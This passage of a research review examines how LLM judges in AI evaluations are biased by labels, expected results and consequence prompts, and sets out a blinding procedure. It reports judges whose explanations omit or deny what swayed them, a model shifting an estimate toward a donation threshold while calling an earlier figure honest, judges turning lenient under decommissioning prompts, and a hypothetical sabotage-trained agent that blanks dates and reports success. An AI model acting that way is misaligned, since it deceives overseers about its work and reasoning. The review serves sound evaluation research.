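In most experiments on this question, the judges' explanations rarely mentioned what had influenced their verdicts. A developer who can't remove a disclosure from the material therefore can't rely on the explanations to show which verdicts to discard, such as one where the judge failed a run because an expert had already failed it. The main exceptions are judges that investigate with tools, which sometimes write down the right conclusion and then openly defer to the disclosure.

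### False labels of source and date

In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose the better of two texts and explain why. They used 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of plain-language explanations from Reddit, and 100 pairs of short stories from the LitBench benchmark. After each pair, they added an invented one-sentence label for each text, for instance saying that one dated from 2025 and the other from 1950. They then repeated the test with the labels swapped. A judge that ignored the labels would choose the first text equally often both times.

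GPT-4o chose the first ELI5 answer 72% of the time when that answer was labelled 2025 and 42% when it was labelled 1950, a shift of 30 points. Gemini's choices shifted by 16 points. On the stories, GPT-4o's choices shifted by 16 points and Gemini's by 4. GPT-4o also favoured answers labelled as an expert's over those labelled as from an "unknown source", with a shift of 18 points.

None of the explanations mentioned a label. The judges instead praised qualities such as clarity and completeness. If swapping the labels changes the choice on 30 of 100 pairs, the labels must have affected at least one of the two verdicts on each of those 30 pairs. A judge that disclosed this influence would have mentioned the labels in at least 30 of its 200 explanations, or 15%, so the judges' explanations left out something that affected their verdicts.

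The answer format partly explains why the judge's explanation didn't mention the influence. The judge had to give the number of the better text before its reason. A language model writes its answer in order, so the written reason came too late to affect the choice. The experiment shows that a justification written after the verdict can leave out what influenced it, but a judge that reasons before it answers might be more likely to mention the influence.

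*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to six judges and added labels for the writer's age, gender, ethnicity and education. The results for GPT-4o with date labels are identical in the two papers, so they count as one piece of evidence. Most judges still almost never mentioned the labels, but two sometimes did. The table shows selected results.

| Judge | Label | Texts | Size of shift | Explanations that mention the label |
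|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | Date | Stories | 71 points | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Date | ELI5 | 37 points | 46% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Date | Stories | 31 points | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Ethnicity | ELI5 | 0 points | 25% |
| Qwen3-235B | Date | ELI5 | 32 points | 57% |
| Qwen3-235B | Education | Stories | 74 points | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B | Ethnicity | ELI5 | 3 points | 46% |

A developer who flagged every explanation that mentioned a label would miss Claude 3 Haiku entirely, although its choices depended heavily on the dates. They would also flag many explanations that mention ethnicity, which hardly affected the choices. On ELI5, Qwen3-235B mentioned the date labels 57% of the time and the ethnicity labels 46% of the time, so a mention multiplies the odds that the label was a date rather than an ethnicity by only about 1.2.

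Mentioning a label also didn't stop a judge from following it. Gemma and Qwen often mentioned the dates on ELI5, and their verdicts still shifted by more than 30 points. On the stories, they almost never mentioned the dates, but the shifts were nearly as large. How often a judge mentions a label may therefore depend on the material.

Neither paper explains how the researchers counted mentions, and smaller shifts are uncertain with only 100 pairs per test. The experiments are also limited because a label such as "expert" only implies quality and doesn't state a result.

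### Reasoning traces about consequences

Some judges write out their reasoning before they give a verdict, and this trace might show more about what influenced them than a justification written afterward. *Context Over Content* tested whether a trace shows that something in the prompt moved the verdict, using the prompts about retraining, decommissioning and deployment mentioned earlier. The study is only indirect evidence here because those prompts disclose consequences, not an expected result.

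The study used a fixed set of 1,520 responses to questions from three benchmarks. The set included safe responses, refusals, subtly flawed or harmful responses, and openly harmful ones. Three judges labelled each response safe or unsafe under four system prompts, for a total of 18,240 judgments. The baseline prompt was a single sentence describing the judge as a helpful assistant. The other three each added a paragraph giving a different consequence of the scores, which was retraining for low scores, permanent removal for low scores, or deployment to millions of users for high scores.

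DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, labelled 33.1% of the subtly harmful responses from the HarmBench benchmark unsafe at baseline and 23.3% with the deployment prompt. This drop of 9.8 percentage points is the paper's headline result. The abstract links it to threats of retraining or decommissioning, but the deployment prompt promised a reward for high scores. The researchers had expected that prompt to make judges stricter.

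The evidence for a general shift toward leniency is weaker than the paper suggests. It reports that 58 of 72 results on the two safety benchmarks, HarmBench and WildGuard, were lenient, but this count includes results that didn't change. In the detailed tables, the share labelled unsafe fell in 46 results, stayed the same in 10 and rose in 16. Almost all of the imbalance comes from HarmBench, which had 30 falls and 3 rises. WildGuard had 16 falls and 13 rises.

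The paper's significance test also wrongly treats the 72 results as independent. Each judge's results with the three added paragraphs are compared with the same baseline, so if a judge happened to label too many responses unsafe at baseline, all three paragraphs would appear to make it more lenient. The judges also read the same responses, so an unusual set of responses could affect all of them. And the experiment had no neutral paragraph of similar length, so the extra text alone might have caused some of the shift.

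The paper claims that none of the 32-billion-parameter judge's 4,560 reasoning traces acknowledged the consequences. The researchers searched the traces for fixed phrases such as "retrain", "millions of users" and "my verdict will", so they would have missed a trace that raised the same concern in other words.

The phrase list also includes ordinary words, such as "consequence", "permanently" and "production", that a judge could use without thinking about its own verdict. Among thousands of traces about harmful requests, at least a few should contain such words, so a count of exactly zero may mean the search didn't work as intended. Running the search on traces known to contain these words would show whether it works. The detailed tables also list only 3,460 judgments by this model with the added paragraphs, not 4,560.

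Even if the search worked, the consequences may have had no influence on most verdicts. The shift of −9.8 points is a net change in about 15 of 150 verdicts, so even a judge that reported every influence might have mentioned the consequences in only a tenth of those traces. The other two judges wrote no separate reasoning to search. The study gives some reason to doubt that traces reveal an influence, but it doesn't establish that the influence can't be seen in them.

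### Explanations that change while the verdict stays the same

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) measured how explanations changed instead of only looking for a mention. Five small open-weight judges compared two summaries of the same document and could call a tie. In most of the tests, one LLM had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so neither deserved to win. The labels attributed one summary to an LLM and the other to an older technique that extracts sentences from the document.

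The experiment had five conditions:

| Condition | What the judge received | What the condition isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | No labels | How the judge chooses from the texts alone |
| True | The correct source labels | The effect of accurate information about the source |
| Flipped | The same labels, swapped | Whether the verdict follows the labels or the texts |
| Placebo | A credible badge with no real information | The effect of having any label at all |
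| Revealed afterwards | Flipped labels for a first verdict, then the true labels | Whether a corrected label changes a verdict already given |

This design is more informative than swapping labels alone, because the blind condition gives a reference point and the placebo separates the effect of a label's content from the effect of having a label at all. However, when the same LLM wrote both summaries, "true" and "flipped" only refer to the two opposite ways to assign the labels.

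The results for rankings are hard to interpret. Tapwal and colleagues calculated what share of the change from the blind verdicts went toward the summary that the label favoured. For judges that gave a direct verdict, the share was 1.00 with true labels and about 0 with flipped labels. If a judge followed the labels, its share should have been high in both conditions. The share also doesn't measure the size of the change, so one changed verdict in a thousand could produce a 1.00.

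When the researchers revealed the true labels afterwards, these judges changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts. This looks like strong evidence that a label alone can reverse a verdict. But none of the five conditions asked for a second verdict without new labels, and some judges may change their answer simply because someone asks again. (The researchers also tested a remedy that makes the judge record its evidence before choosing.)

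To study explanations separately, Tapwal and colleagues compared them only where the labelled verdict matched the blind one. They converted each explanation into a vector that represents its meaning and measured the distance between the two vectors:

$$\delta = \frac{1 - \cos(e_{\text{labelled}}, e_{\text{blind}})}{2}$$

A distance of 0 means the two vectors point in the same direction, and 1 means they point in opposite directions. The researchers reported distances of 0.75 to 0.81, which they interpret as substantial rewriting. But by this formula, a distance of 0.75 requires a cosine of −0.5, so the vectors would point in partly opposite directions, which is hardly plausible for two explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries. When the researchers padded a summary or made its tone more confident, the same measure gave distances of only 0.13 to 0.18 for direct verdicts. The larger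 figures need checking before anyone relies on them.

A second measure was how often an explanation's wording was closer to a description of the favoured label than to a description of the other label. The share was about 43% for Mistral 7B, 25% to 35% for Llama 3.1 8B, and 10% or less for the other three judges. For Mistral and Llama, the placebo badge gave similar figures to the source labels. An explanation that ignored the labels would also be closer to one description or the other by chance, so these figures mean little without the same measure for blind explanations. Tapwal and colleagues caution that their measures depend on the scoring method and report no confidence intervals.

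Despite these problems, the study raises the possibility that a judge might fail a run with or without a disclosure but give a different reason in each case. Comparing verdicts wouldn't reveal this, and the success rate would be unaffected. But the explanations could still mislead a developer who used them to decide what to fix, or a researcher who used them to sort failures into types.

### Labels in a file that the judge opens

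Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, tested newer judges in a setting closer to agent evaluation. The judges were coding agents with tools, based on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6-Max. Each judge opened a data file with ten questions and four answers to each, chose the best answers and saved its choices in another file.

Claude Haiku 4.5 had written all the answers. The file attributed them at random to Claude Opus 3, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, so a judge that ignored the names would have chosen each about 25% of the time. All three judges more often chose answers labelled with the names of the two stronger models, Claude Opus 3 and GPT-4o. On mathematical proofs, Claude Opus 4.7 chose answers labelled Claude Opus 3 in 37% of cases and those labelled GPT-4o in 26%. This suggests that Opus 4.7 also had some preference for its own developer's model,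 although GPT-5.4 showed such a preference between the two stronger models only on the ordinary questions, not on the proofs.

Betley and colleagues had an LLM check the text that the agents wrote for the user. It found no mention of possible bias, or of using the labels to grade, in any of 1,500 runs (250 for each judge on each of two sets of questions). GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku's earlier failure to mention the influence was therefore not just a weakness of older models. But the researchers didn't check the agents' reasoning or tool calls, so an agent may have referred to the labels there.

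A judge's tool calls can reveal whether it loaded the labels, which its explanation can't. A developer can therefore check the log for the columns a judge opened, without having to trust its account of why it chose an answer. When Betley and colleagues instructed the judging agents to load only the question and answer columns, the bias disappeared for both Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. A vaguer instruction to load the columns suitable for a fair assessment removed the bias only for Claude.

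In another experiment, Betley and colleagues did examine the models' reasoning, and found that it can deny an influence as well as omit it. The models estimated quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The prompt mentioned that the user would donate to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause otherwise. In one case, the good cause would receive the donation if the estimate was below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million, then lowered its estimate to 48, 41 and finally 36 million. In the same reasoning, it described 48 million as its honest answer however the question was framed.

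Qwen3.6-35B, in contrast, wrote openly that it should aim for a number that would support the good cause. These models were estimating quantities, not judging agents, but they show how much models with similarly biased answers can differ in openness. It also matters whether a developer reads the raw reasoning or a summary of it. Betley and colleagues had only summaries for most closed models. When they compared the two for Claude Opus 4.8, the raw reasoning acknowledged the influence less often than the summaries did.

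### Judges that state the right conclusion and then defer

The tool-using judges that Brown and colleagues studied sometimes revealed the influence much more openly. In cases of over-trust, such as the database migration, the judge wrote down the right conclusion and then deferred to the expert. A developer could catch that by reading the explanation, even without a blind verdict to compare it with.

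The type of cue probably accounts for part of the difference from the label experiments. An expert's verdict that contradicts the database creates a conflict the judge has to resolve and may write about, whereas a label that dates a story to 1950 contradicts nothing in the story. The tool-using judges also collected and described their evidence before giving a verdict, while the judges in the label experiments chose first and then gave a short reason. No experiment has yet separated these two explanations.

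Most of the Claude judges' harmful flips were over-trust, but someone reading a single explanation couldn't catch all of them. Unlike the panel that classified the flips, that reader has no blind run for comparison and may not know the true outcome. In the huqin case, for example, the explanation on its own looks like an ordinary strict verdict.

Fabrication and stopping early can be harder to notice. A defect the judge invented looks real in its explanation until somebody checks. If the judge stopped early, everything in its explanation may be true even though it skipped a necessary check.

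### What a reader can and cannot establish

If an explanation cites the disclosure as a reason for the verdict, the developer should discard the verdict and judge the run again without the disclosure. A simple search for words such as "expert" or "previous review" can find some of these cases. The search will also find harmless mentions, as it would have with the ethnicity labels, but judging a run again unnecessarily takes little effort.

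A reader can also check the facts in an explanation against the transcript or the environment, and check the verdict against the criterion. If the judge of the invented migration run writes that thirteen dates are blank but passes the run anyway, the reader can see that the verdict contradicts the criterion "every field unchanged" without knowing whether a disclosure caused the mistake.

An explanation cannot establish that the judge would have given the same verdict without the disclosure. One judge might write that the agent changed the script, ran it without errors and loaded all 200 rows. Another might write that the agent replaced thirteen dates with blanks and then reported success. Both accounts of the run are true, but the first supports a PASS and the second a FAIL. A disclosure could determine which account the judge writes even if the judge never mentions it. The experiments on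 labels, consequences and expert reviews all detected the influence by comparing verdicts on the same material under different prompts. A developer needs to make the same comparison, with and without the disclosure, to know whether it mattered.

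## Leaks found in published evaluations

In the experiments described so far, researchers planted the cues, but expected results also get into judge prompts by accident. *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* reports the clearest documented case. The researchers found an expected score in their own judge prompt, removed it, and had the same judges rescore the same material.

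### An expected score in the judge prompt

The study tested whether nine vision-language models, which read images as well as text, attribute intentions the way people do. It used twelve silent animations from psychology, each about 20 seconds long, in which two triangles move around. In four, one triangle does something like coaxing or mocking the other, in four, one chases or follows the other, and in four, both drift independently. Each model received sixteen frames of a clip as a single image and described what was happening.

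Three inexpensive LLM judges scored each description. They gave it an intention score from 0 to 5 for how far it credited the triangles with mental states, and an appropriateness score from 0 to 3 for how well it fitted the animation's script. The researchers compared the models' averages with published averages for people, whose descriptions human raters had scored. On the clips with coaxing and mocking, non-autistic adults averaged 4.3 for intention and autistic adults averaged 2.9.

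Besides the rubric, the judge prompt contained three pieces of information about each clip:

- the type of clip, such as random movement
- a one-sentence summary of the script, for example that the large triangle coaxes the small one out of a box
- an expected score range, such as 4 to 5 for intention, taken from the non-autistic adults' average of 4.3

The researchers removed only the expected score range from the judge prompt. They kept the type of clip and the script because the human raters in the original psychology studies had known both, and a judge needs the script to grade whether a description fits it. But those raters never received an expected score, and including one in the judge prompt had made the comparison with people partly circular.

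For the check, the judges received the same descriptions and rubric. The researchers ran it on two versions of the image, one with the frames numbered in order and one without numbers. The distances in the table combine the intention and appropriateness scores.

| Clips with coaxing or mocking | Numbered frames, with range | Numbered frames, without | Plain frames, with range | Plain frames, without |
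|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models' mean intention score | 2.46 | 2.31 | 2.33 | 2.25 |
| Distance from non-autistic adults | 1.98 | 2.13 | 2.10 | 2.18 |
| Distance from autistic adults | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.79 |

Telling the judges the expected range raised the mean intention score by 0.15 on the numbered frames and 0.08 on the plain ones, about 8% and 4% of the way from their blind score to the human average. The paper gives no confidence intervals for these shifts, but random variation is probably small because the judges ran at temperature zero and gave identical scores in five repetitions of a validation test.

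The median intention score stayed at 2 throughout, but because the scores are whole numbers, 15% of the descriptions could gain a point without changing the median. The main conclusion also held, since the models' average was closer to that of the autistic adults than to that of the non-autistic adults in both versions.

The researchers call the bias conservative because the range pulled scores up toward the non-autistic average, and they found that the models fall short of it. That holds for the shortfall, which grew when they removed the range, but not for every claim in the paper. According to the abstract, the models' average is more than three times closer to the autistic adults' average than to the non-autistic adults'. The distances on the numbered frames give a ratio of 3.1 with the range in the prompt and 2.9 without it, so the abstract's figure seems to be left over from the original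 scoring. The autistic adults' average lies between the models' scores and 4.3, so a judge that raises its scores toward 4.3 brings the models closer to both groups.

The script and the type of clip stayed in the prompt and may also affect the scores. A judge needs the script to score appropriateness, but it doesn't obviously need either one to score intention. Given a script in which one triangle coaxes the other, it might interpret "the small triangle moves away, then comes back" as a description of reluctance. The researchers kept this information to match the human procedure and didn't test whether removing it changes the intention scores.

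The evaluation software hid each model's name from the judges, but the prompt still included an expected score. A researcher who has hidden one kind of information from a judge should therefore still read the whole prompt for other leaks.

The judges in this study read short descriptions, not transcripts of agent runs, and had no tools, so we can't infer from the small shift how much an expected score would change a verdict on a long run. The wording was also milder than the false expert review that Brown and colleagues used. A judge can accept that people usually score 4 to 5 on a clip and still give a poor description a 1.

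### A prompt that describes the mix of transcripts

Another example comes from research published by Anthropic, which measures how realistic a test looks by pairing its transcript with one from real use. The "realism win rate" is how often an LLM judge mistakes the test for the real one. The judge's prompt states that one transcript comes from a synthetic evaluation designed to test the assistant and the other from a real user.

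In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Menon reprinted this prompt and shortened it for a new experiment. The new version still states that one transcript is real and the other synthetic, but it no longer mentions a test of the assistant's behaviour. Menon thought this would better reflect how suspicious a model might become without a hint. The post doesn't compare results from the two wordings, so the effect of the deleted words is unknown.

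The sentence that remains is true of every pair, and the judge needs it to rank them. But when the judges scored one transcript at a time, no synthetic transcript averaged a higher realism score than any real one. In pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked the synthetic transcript as more realistic 28% to 45% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.5 did so 4% to 7% of the time. We can't attribute this difference to the disclosure alone, because the judge also had a second transcript to compare. Sonnet also preferred the synthetic transcript 30 to 43 percentage points more often when it came second.

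### Participants who can tell what the study is about

The expected result can also leak to the models under study, which changes their behaviour. In *The PIMMUR Principles*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 42 studies that use groups of language models to simulate human societies, for example to see how rumours spread. They could evaluate only 34 because the simulation frameworks of the other eight were inaccessible.

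The review checked each study against six requirements, and only three met them all. Two of the requirements concern expectations. A prompt shouldn't instruct the simulated participants to show the behaviour the study is meant to observe, and the participants shouldn't be able to tell what the study is testing.

Zhou and colleagues tested the second of these by giving five models the instructions from each study and asking them to infer its purpose. Human annotators counted an answer as correct if it named the social phenomenon and described how it works. The models were right in 47.6% of cases. A simulated participant would probably infer the purpose less often without being asked.

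The same five models flagged 65.3% of the prompts for excessive steering. That figure is probably too high, because the models often flagged assigned personality traits that human experts considered necessary. Zhou and colleagues relied mainly on human coding to decide whether a study met this requirement.

They also ran five of the simulations again with changed prompts.

| Simulation | Change in the new run | Result |
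|---|---|---|
| Fake news spreads among 30 agents | No instruction to show confirmation bias | Share of agents who believe it falls from 56.11% to 32.78% |
| Three agents become friends or enemies | Agents have personalities and infer relationships from conversation instead of reading labels | Share of "balanced" groups falls from 60.7% to 34.4% |
| Agents pass a message along a chain | No instruction to be as accurate as possible | The message drifts from the original faster |
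| An agent answers a question after learning what others chose | Agents discuss the question instead of reading a tally | The agent changes its answer less often |
| New agents join a network and choose friends | Agents choose after conversations, without seeing friend counts | The network looks more like real data from Twitter |

The fake-news result is the easiest to interpret because the new run only deleted one instruction. The original prompt told agents to favour information that fitted their beliefs, so the study partly measured whether they followed instructions. The message-chain result is weaker evidence because an instruction to be accurate arguably defines a different task. The new design made the friendship-network simulation more realistic, so removing an expectation doesn't always make the reported phenomenon disappear.

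The simulation with three agents tested the psychologist Fritz Heider's theory that such groups tend toward balance, for instance with two friends sharing an enemy. When the prompt labelled every relationship, agents often recognized the theory and cited it in their reasoning to justify their choices. Zhou and colleagues tested the changes separately and found that hiding the study's purpose reduced the share of balanced groups by 26%. Giving the agents personalities reduced it by 14%, and having them interact made almost no difference by itself.

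The researchers have to rerun these simulations in full, because judging the existing runs again with a blind judge would not fix them. If agents believed a false story because their prompt told them to show confirmation bias, a blind judge would still correctly count them as believers. In the study with the triangles, only the judging had to be repeated, because the models had never seen the expected scores and their descriptions were still usable.

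### Answers that leaked to the agent

Leaked text can also give an agent the answer to its task. In *Self-Reflective APIs*, Canedo (2026) studied how agents recover when another program rejects their request. In the main experiment, agents submitted recipes to a conversion service with unusual rules, such as a ban on coconut milk in French dishes. After a rejection, one group of runs got a generic error message, another got a diagnosis in plain English, and a third got the diagnosis plus a suggested fix in a format that software can apply directly.

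In an early version, the plain diagnosis did about as well as the diagnosis with the fix, which would have reversed the paper's main conclusion. Canedo traced this to two leaks. The plain-English messages already named the fix, including the exact brand of flour or the exact amount, so both groups had the answer. Removing these details widened the gap less than expected, which led Canedo to the second leak. The agent's prompt included the task descriptions and success criteria, one of which stated that the agent should replace coconut milk with regular milk or cream. This helped the agents in all three groups and made the suggested fixes look less useful.

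After Canedo removed both leaks, the suggested fix raised the success rate from 60.0% to 96.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 46.7% to 86.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, with 30 attempts in each group. For GPT-4o mini, the rate rose from 50.0% to 63.3%, which could be due to chance. The paper doesn't give the success rates from before the audit, so the exact size of the distortion is unknown.

A program, not an LLM judge, checked whether each request met the rules. The case still matters for judge prompts because the same sentence can be proper in one prompt and a leak in another. "Replace coconut milk with regular milk or cream" is a useful criterion for a judge, but it gives the task away if the agent sees it. A developer who keeps all the notes for a task in one file can easily send some of them to the wrong model.

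Canedo published a script that looks for such leaks. It collects the correct values from the program that checks the requests, adds a list of likely paraphrases, and searches for them in every task field that the agent will see. A developer can run it automatically before each evaluation. But it can't catch a hint whose wording isn't on the list. Similarly, searching judge prompts for the word "expected" would find an expected score range but miss a label such as "sabotage-trained".

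### What evaluation tools pass to the judge

Some disclosures could come from what evaluation software includes by default, so the table covers four common tools. Inspect is a framework from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and UK AISI's *Model Grading* describes Inspect's LLM judge. Petri, which began at Anthropic, tests models for misbehaviour in simulated conversations. Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* describes the current version. The table also covers Vally, the Microsoft tool with the readable timeline, and the example prompt in Promptfoo's *model graded closedqa*.

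| Tool | What the judge receives | What a developer can add |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Question, final answer, criterion, grading instructions | The full conversation, other instructions, or a custom template with any field from the dataset's metadata |
| Petri | Complete transcript, list of qualities to score | Instructions that give the judge context |
| Vally | Transcript, rubric | A custom prompt instead of the rubric |
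| Promptfoo | Question, criterion, response | A custom prompt |

None of these tools has a documented default field for a run's expected outcome or experimental condition. AWS also publishes judge prompts for its Bedrock service, and the prompt for grading instruction-following has slots for the original request and the response. As described earlier, OpenSearch and UiPath do pass expected outcomes or behaviour to the judge.

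In Inspect, the criterion comes from a dataset field called "target", where a developer could enter a prediction by mistake. If a researcher records "sabotage-trained" in the metadata to sort the results later, the judge will see that label only if a custom template includes the field.

Inspect also has defences against manipulation of the judge. It marks the start and end of each part of the prompt with a random code, so a model under evaluation can't pass off its own text as part of the judge's instructions. UK AISI deliberately leaves the developer's own instructions untouched, so the developer's expectations can still influence the judge.

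Each Petri test starts from a "seed instruction" that describes the scenario to the model playing the user. One built-in seed asks that model to play someone at the start of a manic episode and try to win support for destructive plans. Showing this seed to the judge would disclose which misbehaviour the test was meant to provoke. Meridian Labs describes the judge's input as the transcript and the qualities to score, and doesn't mention the seed. In an earlier version, the standard placeholders in the judge's template also covered only these qualities and their scores, according to Safety Research's *Scorers*. However, the current software lets developers add context for the judge, which could include the seed, according to Meridian Labs' *inspect_petri*.

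Even without the seed, the qualities that Petri's judge scores show that the transcript comes from a test. They include whether the model playing the user set up a valid scenario and whether the model under test suspected that it was being evaluated. Safety Research's *Scorer* lists 36 default qualities for the earlier version, most of them kinds of bad or unwanted behaviour. Such a list may encourage the judge to find problems, as a plain instruction to check for errors did in the experiments by Brown and colleagues. The list should distort comparisons between models less, because every model tested with the defaults is scored on the same qualities. The documentation reports no test of the list's effect on the judge.

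### How common such leaks are

These cases are not enough to estimate how many published evaluations leaked the expected result to the judge. The triangle and recipe studies were not chosen at random, and each audit covered only that study's prompts. In both, the main conclusion held or became stronger when the leak was removed. Researchers have more reason to look for a fault when a result disappoints them, and they may be less willing to publish a fault that produced their finding. Leaks that favour the reported result could therefore be more common than these two audits suggest.

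Zhou and colleagues examined many more studies, but they looked at what the simulated participants knew, not what a judge knew. They also selected prominent work, which may not be typical.

Tool documentation can't be used to determine how common disclosures are either, because they would most likely appear in fields that each developer fills in. A template may include a "context" field, for example, without showing whether a developer put a definition or a prediction in it. Estimating how common disclosures are would require a random sample of evaluations and the completed prompts their judges received. Those may be hard to get. Zhou and colleagues had to exclude almost a fifth of their studies because they couldn't access the frameworks.

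## Blinding the judge and instructing it to ignore the disclosure

A developer who finds an expected result in a judge prompt can delete it or tell the judge to ignore it. Deleting it is safer because a judge can't follow a statement it never received, whereas warnings have worked in some experiments and failed in others. But the transcript can reveal the same information, so deleting the statement may not be enough. A developer can also delete too much and leave the judge without evidence it needs.

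### A blinding procedure

Suppose a researcher has finished runs from two conditions, such as a sabotage-trained model and a control, and wants an LLM judge to score them blind.

1. List everything that reaches the judge. Print the completed prompts for several runs from each condition, since a template doesn't show what people typed into its fields. If the judge has tools, include the files and databases it can open.
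2. Sort each item into criterion, evidence or disclosure, and delete the disclosures. "All 200 rows with every field unchanged" is a criterion, the transcript and the two tables are evidence, and "sabotage-trained" is a disclosure. Some sentences need rewriting: "The agent should keep every date but will probably blank some" becomes "Success requires every date to match".
3. Freeze the transcripts. After judging starts, nobody should edit a transcript, rerun an agent or drop a run because its score looks odd.
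4. Replace the names of conditions and models with random codes, using a new code for each run. If every sabotage-trained run had the code B, a judge that read several transcripts in one session could form an opinion of B.
5. Keep the key that links codes to conditions away from whoever runs the judge. That person decides whether to repeat a failed call and how to count an answer that is neither PASS nor FAIL, and those decisions could favour the expected result.
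6. Shuffle the runs, so that their order doesn't reveal the condition. If the provider updates the judge model halfway through, shuffling also spreads the change over both conditions.
7. Use the key only after saving every verdict and writing down how to analyse them.

Gharat and Komiyama (2026), in *SGHA*, followed a similar protocol to evaluate a system that reads machine-learning papers and proposes research problems. They compared 15 of its proposals with 15 from each of three other set-ups. The researchers froze all 60 proposals, put them into a common format and hid the method names. Five LLM judges from different companies then scored them, and the researchers used the key matching proposals to methods only when they processed the scores.

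The proposals still looked different in the common format. If a method hadn't produced a field, the researchers marked it as not provided. All 15 SGHA proposals had a formal problem statement and a list of ambiguities, and none of the other 45 had either. A judge could therefore have separated SGHA's proposals from the rest without seeing a name.

Being able to tell the groups of proposals apart doesn't bias a judge unless it also has a reason to expect one group to be better. The proposals may have given the judges such a reason. An SGHA example printed in the paper traces its problem to a "verification-passed structural gap". If the judges also saw that wording, they had been shown a claim that the idea had already passed a check. Even a small effect could have mattered, because SGHA averaged 5.99 out of 10 for overall quality and the closest competitor averaged 5.84.

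*Agents-as-Peers* (Margalit, Avram et al., 2026) tested how much hiding names and shuffling the order changed the scores. Twelve models answered the same 420 questions and scored one another's answers from 1 to 10. They did this three times: with names visible and the order shuffled, with names hidden and the order fixed, and with names hidden and the order shuffled. Each version produced 55,440 scores, excluding those that models gave their own answers.

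Visible names raised the scores of some models and lowered those of others, so leaving them in would have distorted the ranking. When the order was fixed, the model in the first position scored 0.39 points higher than when the order was shuffled. But the same model always held that position, so the experiment can't show whether other models would have gained as much from it.

### What the transcript still reveals

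The transcript may reveal the condition even if the judge's prompt doesn't. In the invented migration, the database might be in a folder called "sabotage_v2". The agent might mention which model it is, or the transcript might begin with the agent's system prompt, which told it to corrupt a few rows. A judge with tools could also find the condition in a log file or in the name of the experiment's folder.

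A script can replace names and file paths with neutral ones. It has to make the same replacements in the environment, or a judge with tools will look for files under names that exist only in the transcript. It should also treat both conditions alike, because if only the sabotage-trained runs contain the word "REDACTED", the judge can use that word to identify them.

The agent's system prompt needs more care because it can contain the grading criterion as well as information about the experimental condition. The judge needs the rule that every date must match, but it doesn't need a sentence about the agent's training. In studies of misbehaviour, the criterion and the condition can be impossible to separate. Whether deleting a backup counts as misbehaviour may depend on whether the system prompt authorised it, so the researcher has to show the judge that part of the prompt even though it also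 suggests which condition the run came from.

Writing style and habits are even harder to hide. Earlier we saw that Claude often called a tool and wrote to the customer in the same turn, which could let a judge identify it without seeing its name. Another model could rewrite every transcript in a neutral style, but it might leave out the one edit that shows how the dates became blank. Margalit and colleagues instead told judges to ignore writing style and not to guess who the authors were. They acknowledge that style may still weaken the blinding.

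Most models in their experiment scored their own answers higher than the other models did, even with names hidden. They may have recognised their own work, preferred its style without recognising it, or scored every model's answers generously. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

The agent's claims about its own success should usually stay in the transcript. A claim like "All 200 rows are in place" suggests a verdict, but it is also part of the agent's behavior, and a judge may need it to decide whether the agent misled its user. In Li's experiment, closing messages had no detectable average effect on judges that could read the patch, so keeping them may do little harm when the judge can check the work directly.

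### Asking the judge to guess the condition

A researcher can test the blinding by asking the judge to guess which condition each run came from. For the migration runs, the question could be: "Some of these agents had sabotage training and others did not. Which kind produced this transcript?" The researcher should ask this in a new session after the judge has scored every run, because the question reveals that there are two conditions.

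With 200 runs split equally between two conditions, a judge that guesses at random will usually be right on between 43% and 57% of them. A judge that is right on 80% has found a clue to the condition in the material. The researcher can ask the judge what it based its guesses on, search for that clue in the other transcripts, remove it and repeat the test. The judge's explanation may be wrong or incomplete, but a specific clue, such as a folder name, is easy to check.

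The judge can also beat chance without any leak if the two kinds of agent perform differently. Suppose the control agents succeed on 60% of tasks and the sabotage-trained agents on 40%. A judge that guesses "control" for every success and "sabotage-trained" for every failure will be right 60% of the time, even though it used only the result it was supposed to assess.

To rule this out, the researcher needs to compare runs with the same true outcome. The judge should guess "control" about equally often for both kinds of agent among successful runs, and likewise among failed runs. In the example, it guesses "control" for every success from either kind, so there is no sign of a leak. If it guessed "control" for 80% of the control agents' successes and 30% of the sabotage-trained agents' successes, something other than the outcome would be revealing the condition, such as a file name or a real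 difference in how the agents work.

A correct guess doesn't prove that the clue changed any verdict, since a judge may recognise a condition without expecting a particular result from it. Guesses at chance are reassuring but not conclusive, because a clue the judge misses when asked directly might still influence its scoring.

### Judges that see too little

The experiments by Kumar and colleagues show what can happen when a developer withholds evidence. Their "blind" judge does not have the source material.

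In one example, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system retrieved three passages and answered that they didn't give enough information. In three runs, the judge saw only this answer and found nothing wrong with it. When it also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

The loss was large across whole datasets too. On claims that people had checked against sources, three judges without the source had a balanced accuracy of 0.565 to 0.587, where guessing would give 0.5. With the source, the same judges reached 0.775 to 0.795. A more expensive judge didn't make up for the missing source, although prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17. On answers with errors marked by human annotators, the most capable judge scored an F1 of 0.217 without the source, while a mid-tier judge with the source scored 0.336.

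Feedback from such a judge can also make a system's work worse. In a test of instruction following, the system's first answers met 84% of the constraints. After it revised them using feedback from a judge that couldn't see the task, they met only 70%. They met 87% when the system was told to revise without feedback, and 90% when it was given a correct list of the failed constraints.

Few developers would hide the whole task from the judge on purpose. But Kumar and colleagues also tried hiding only the constraints, as if these were in a system prompt, while showing the judge the user's request. This did nearly as much damage as hiding the whole task. A developer could create the same situation by deleting an agent's entire system prompt to hide the condition.

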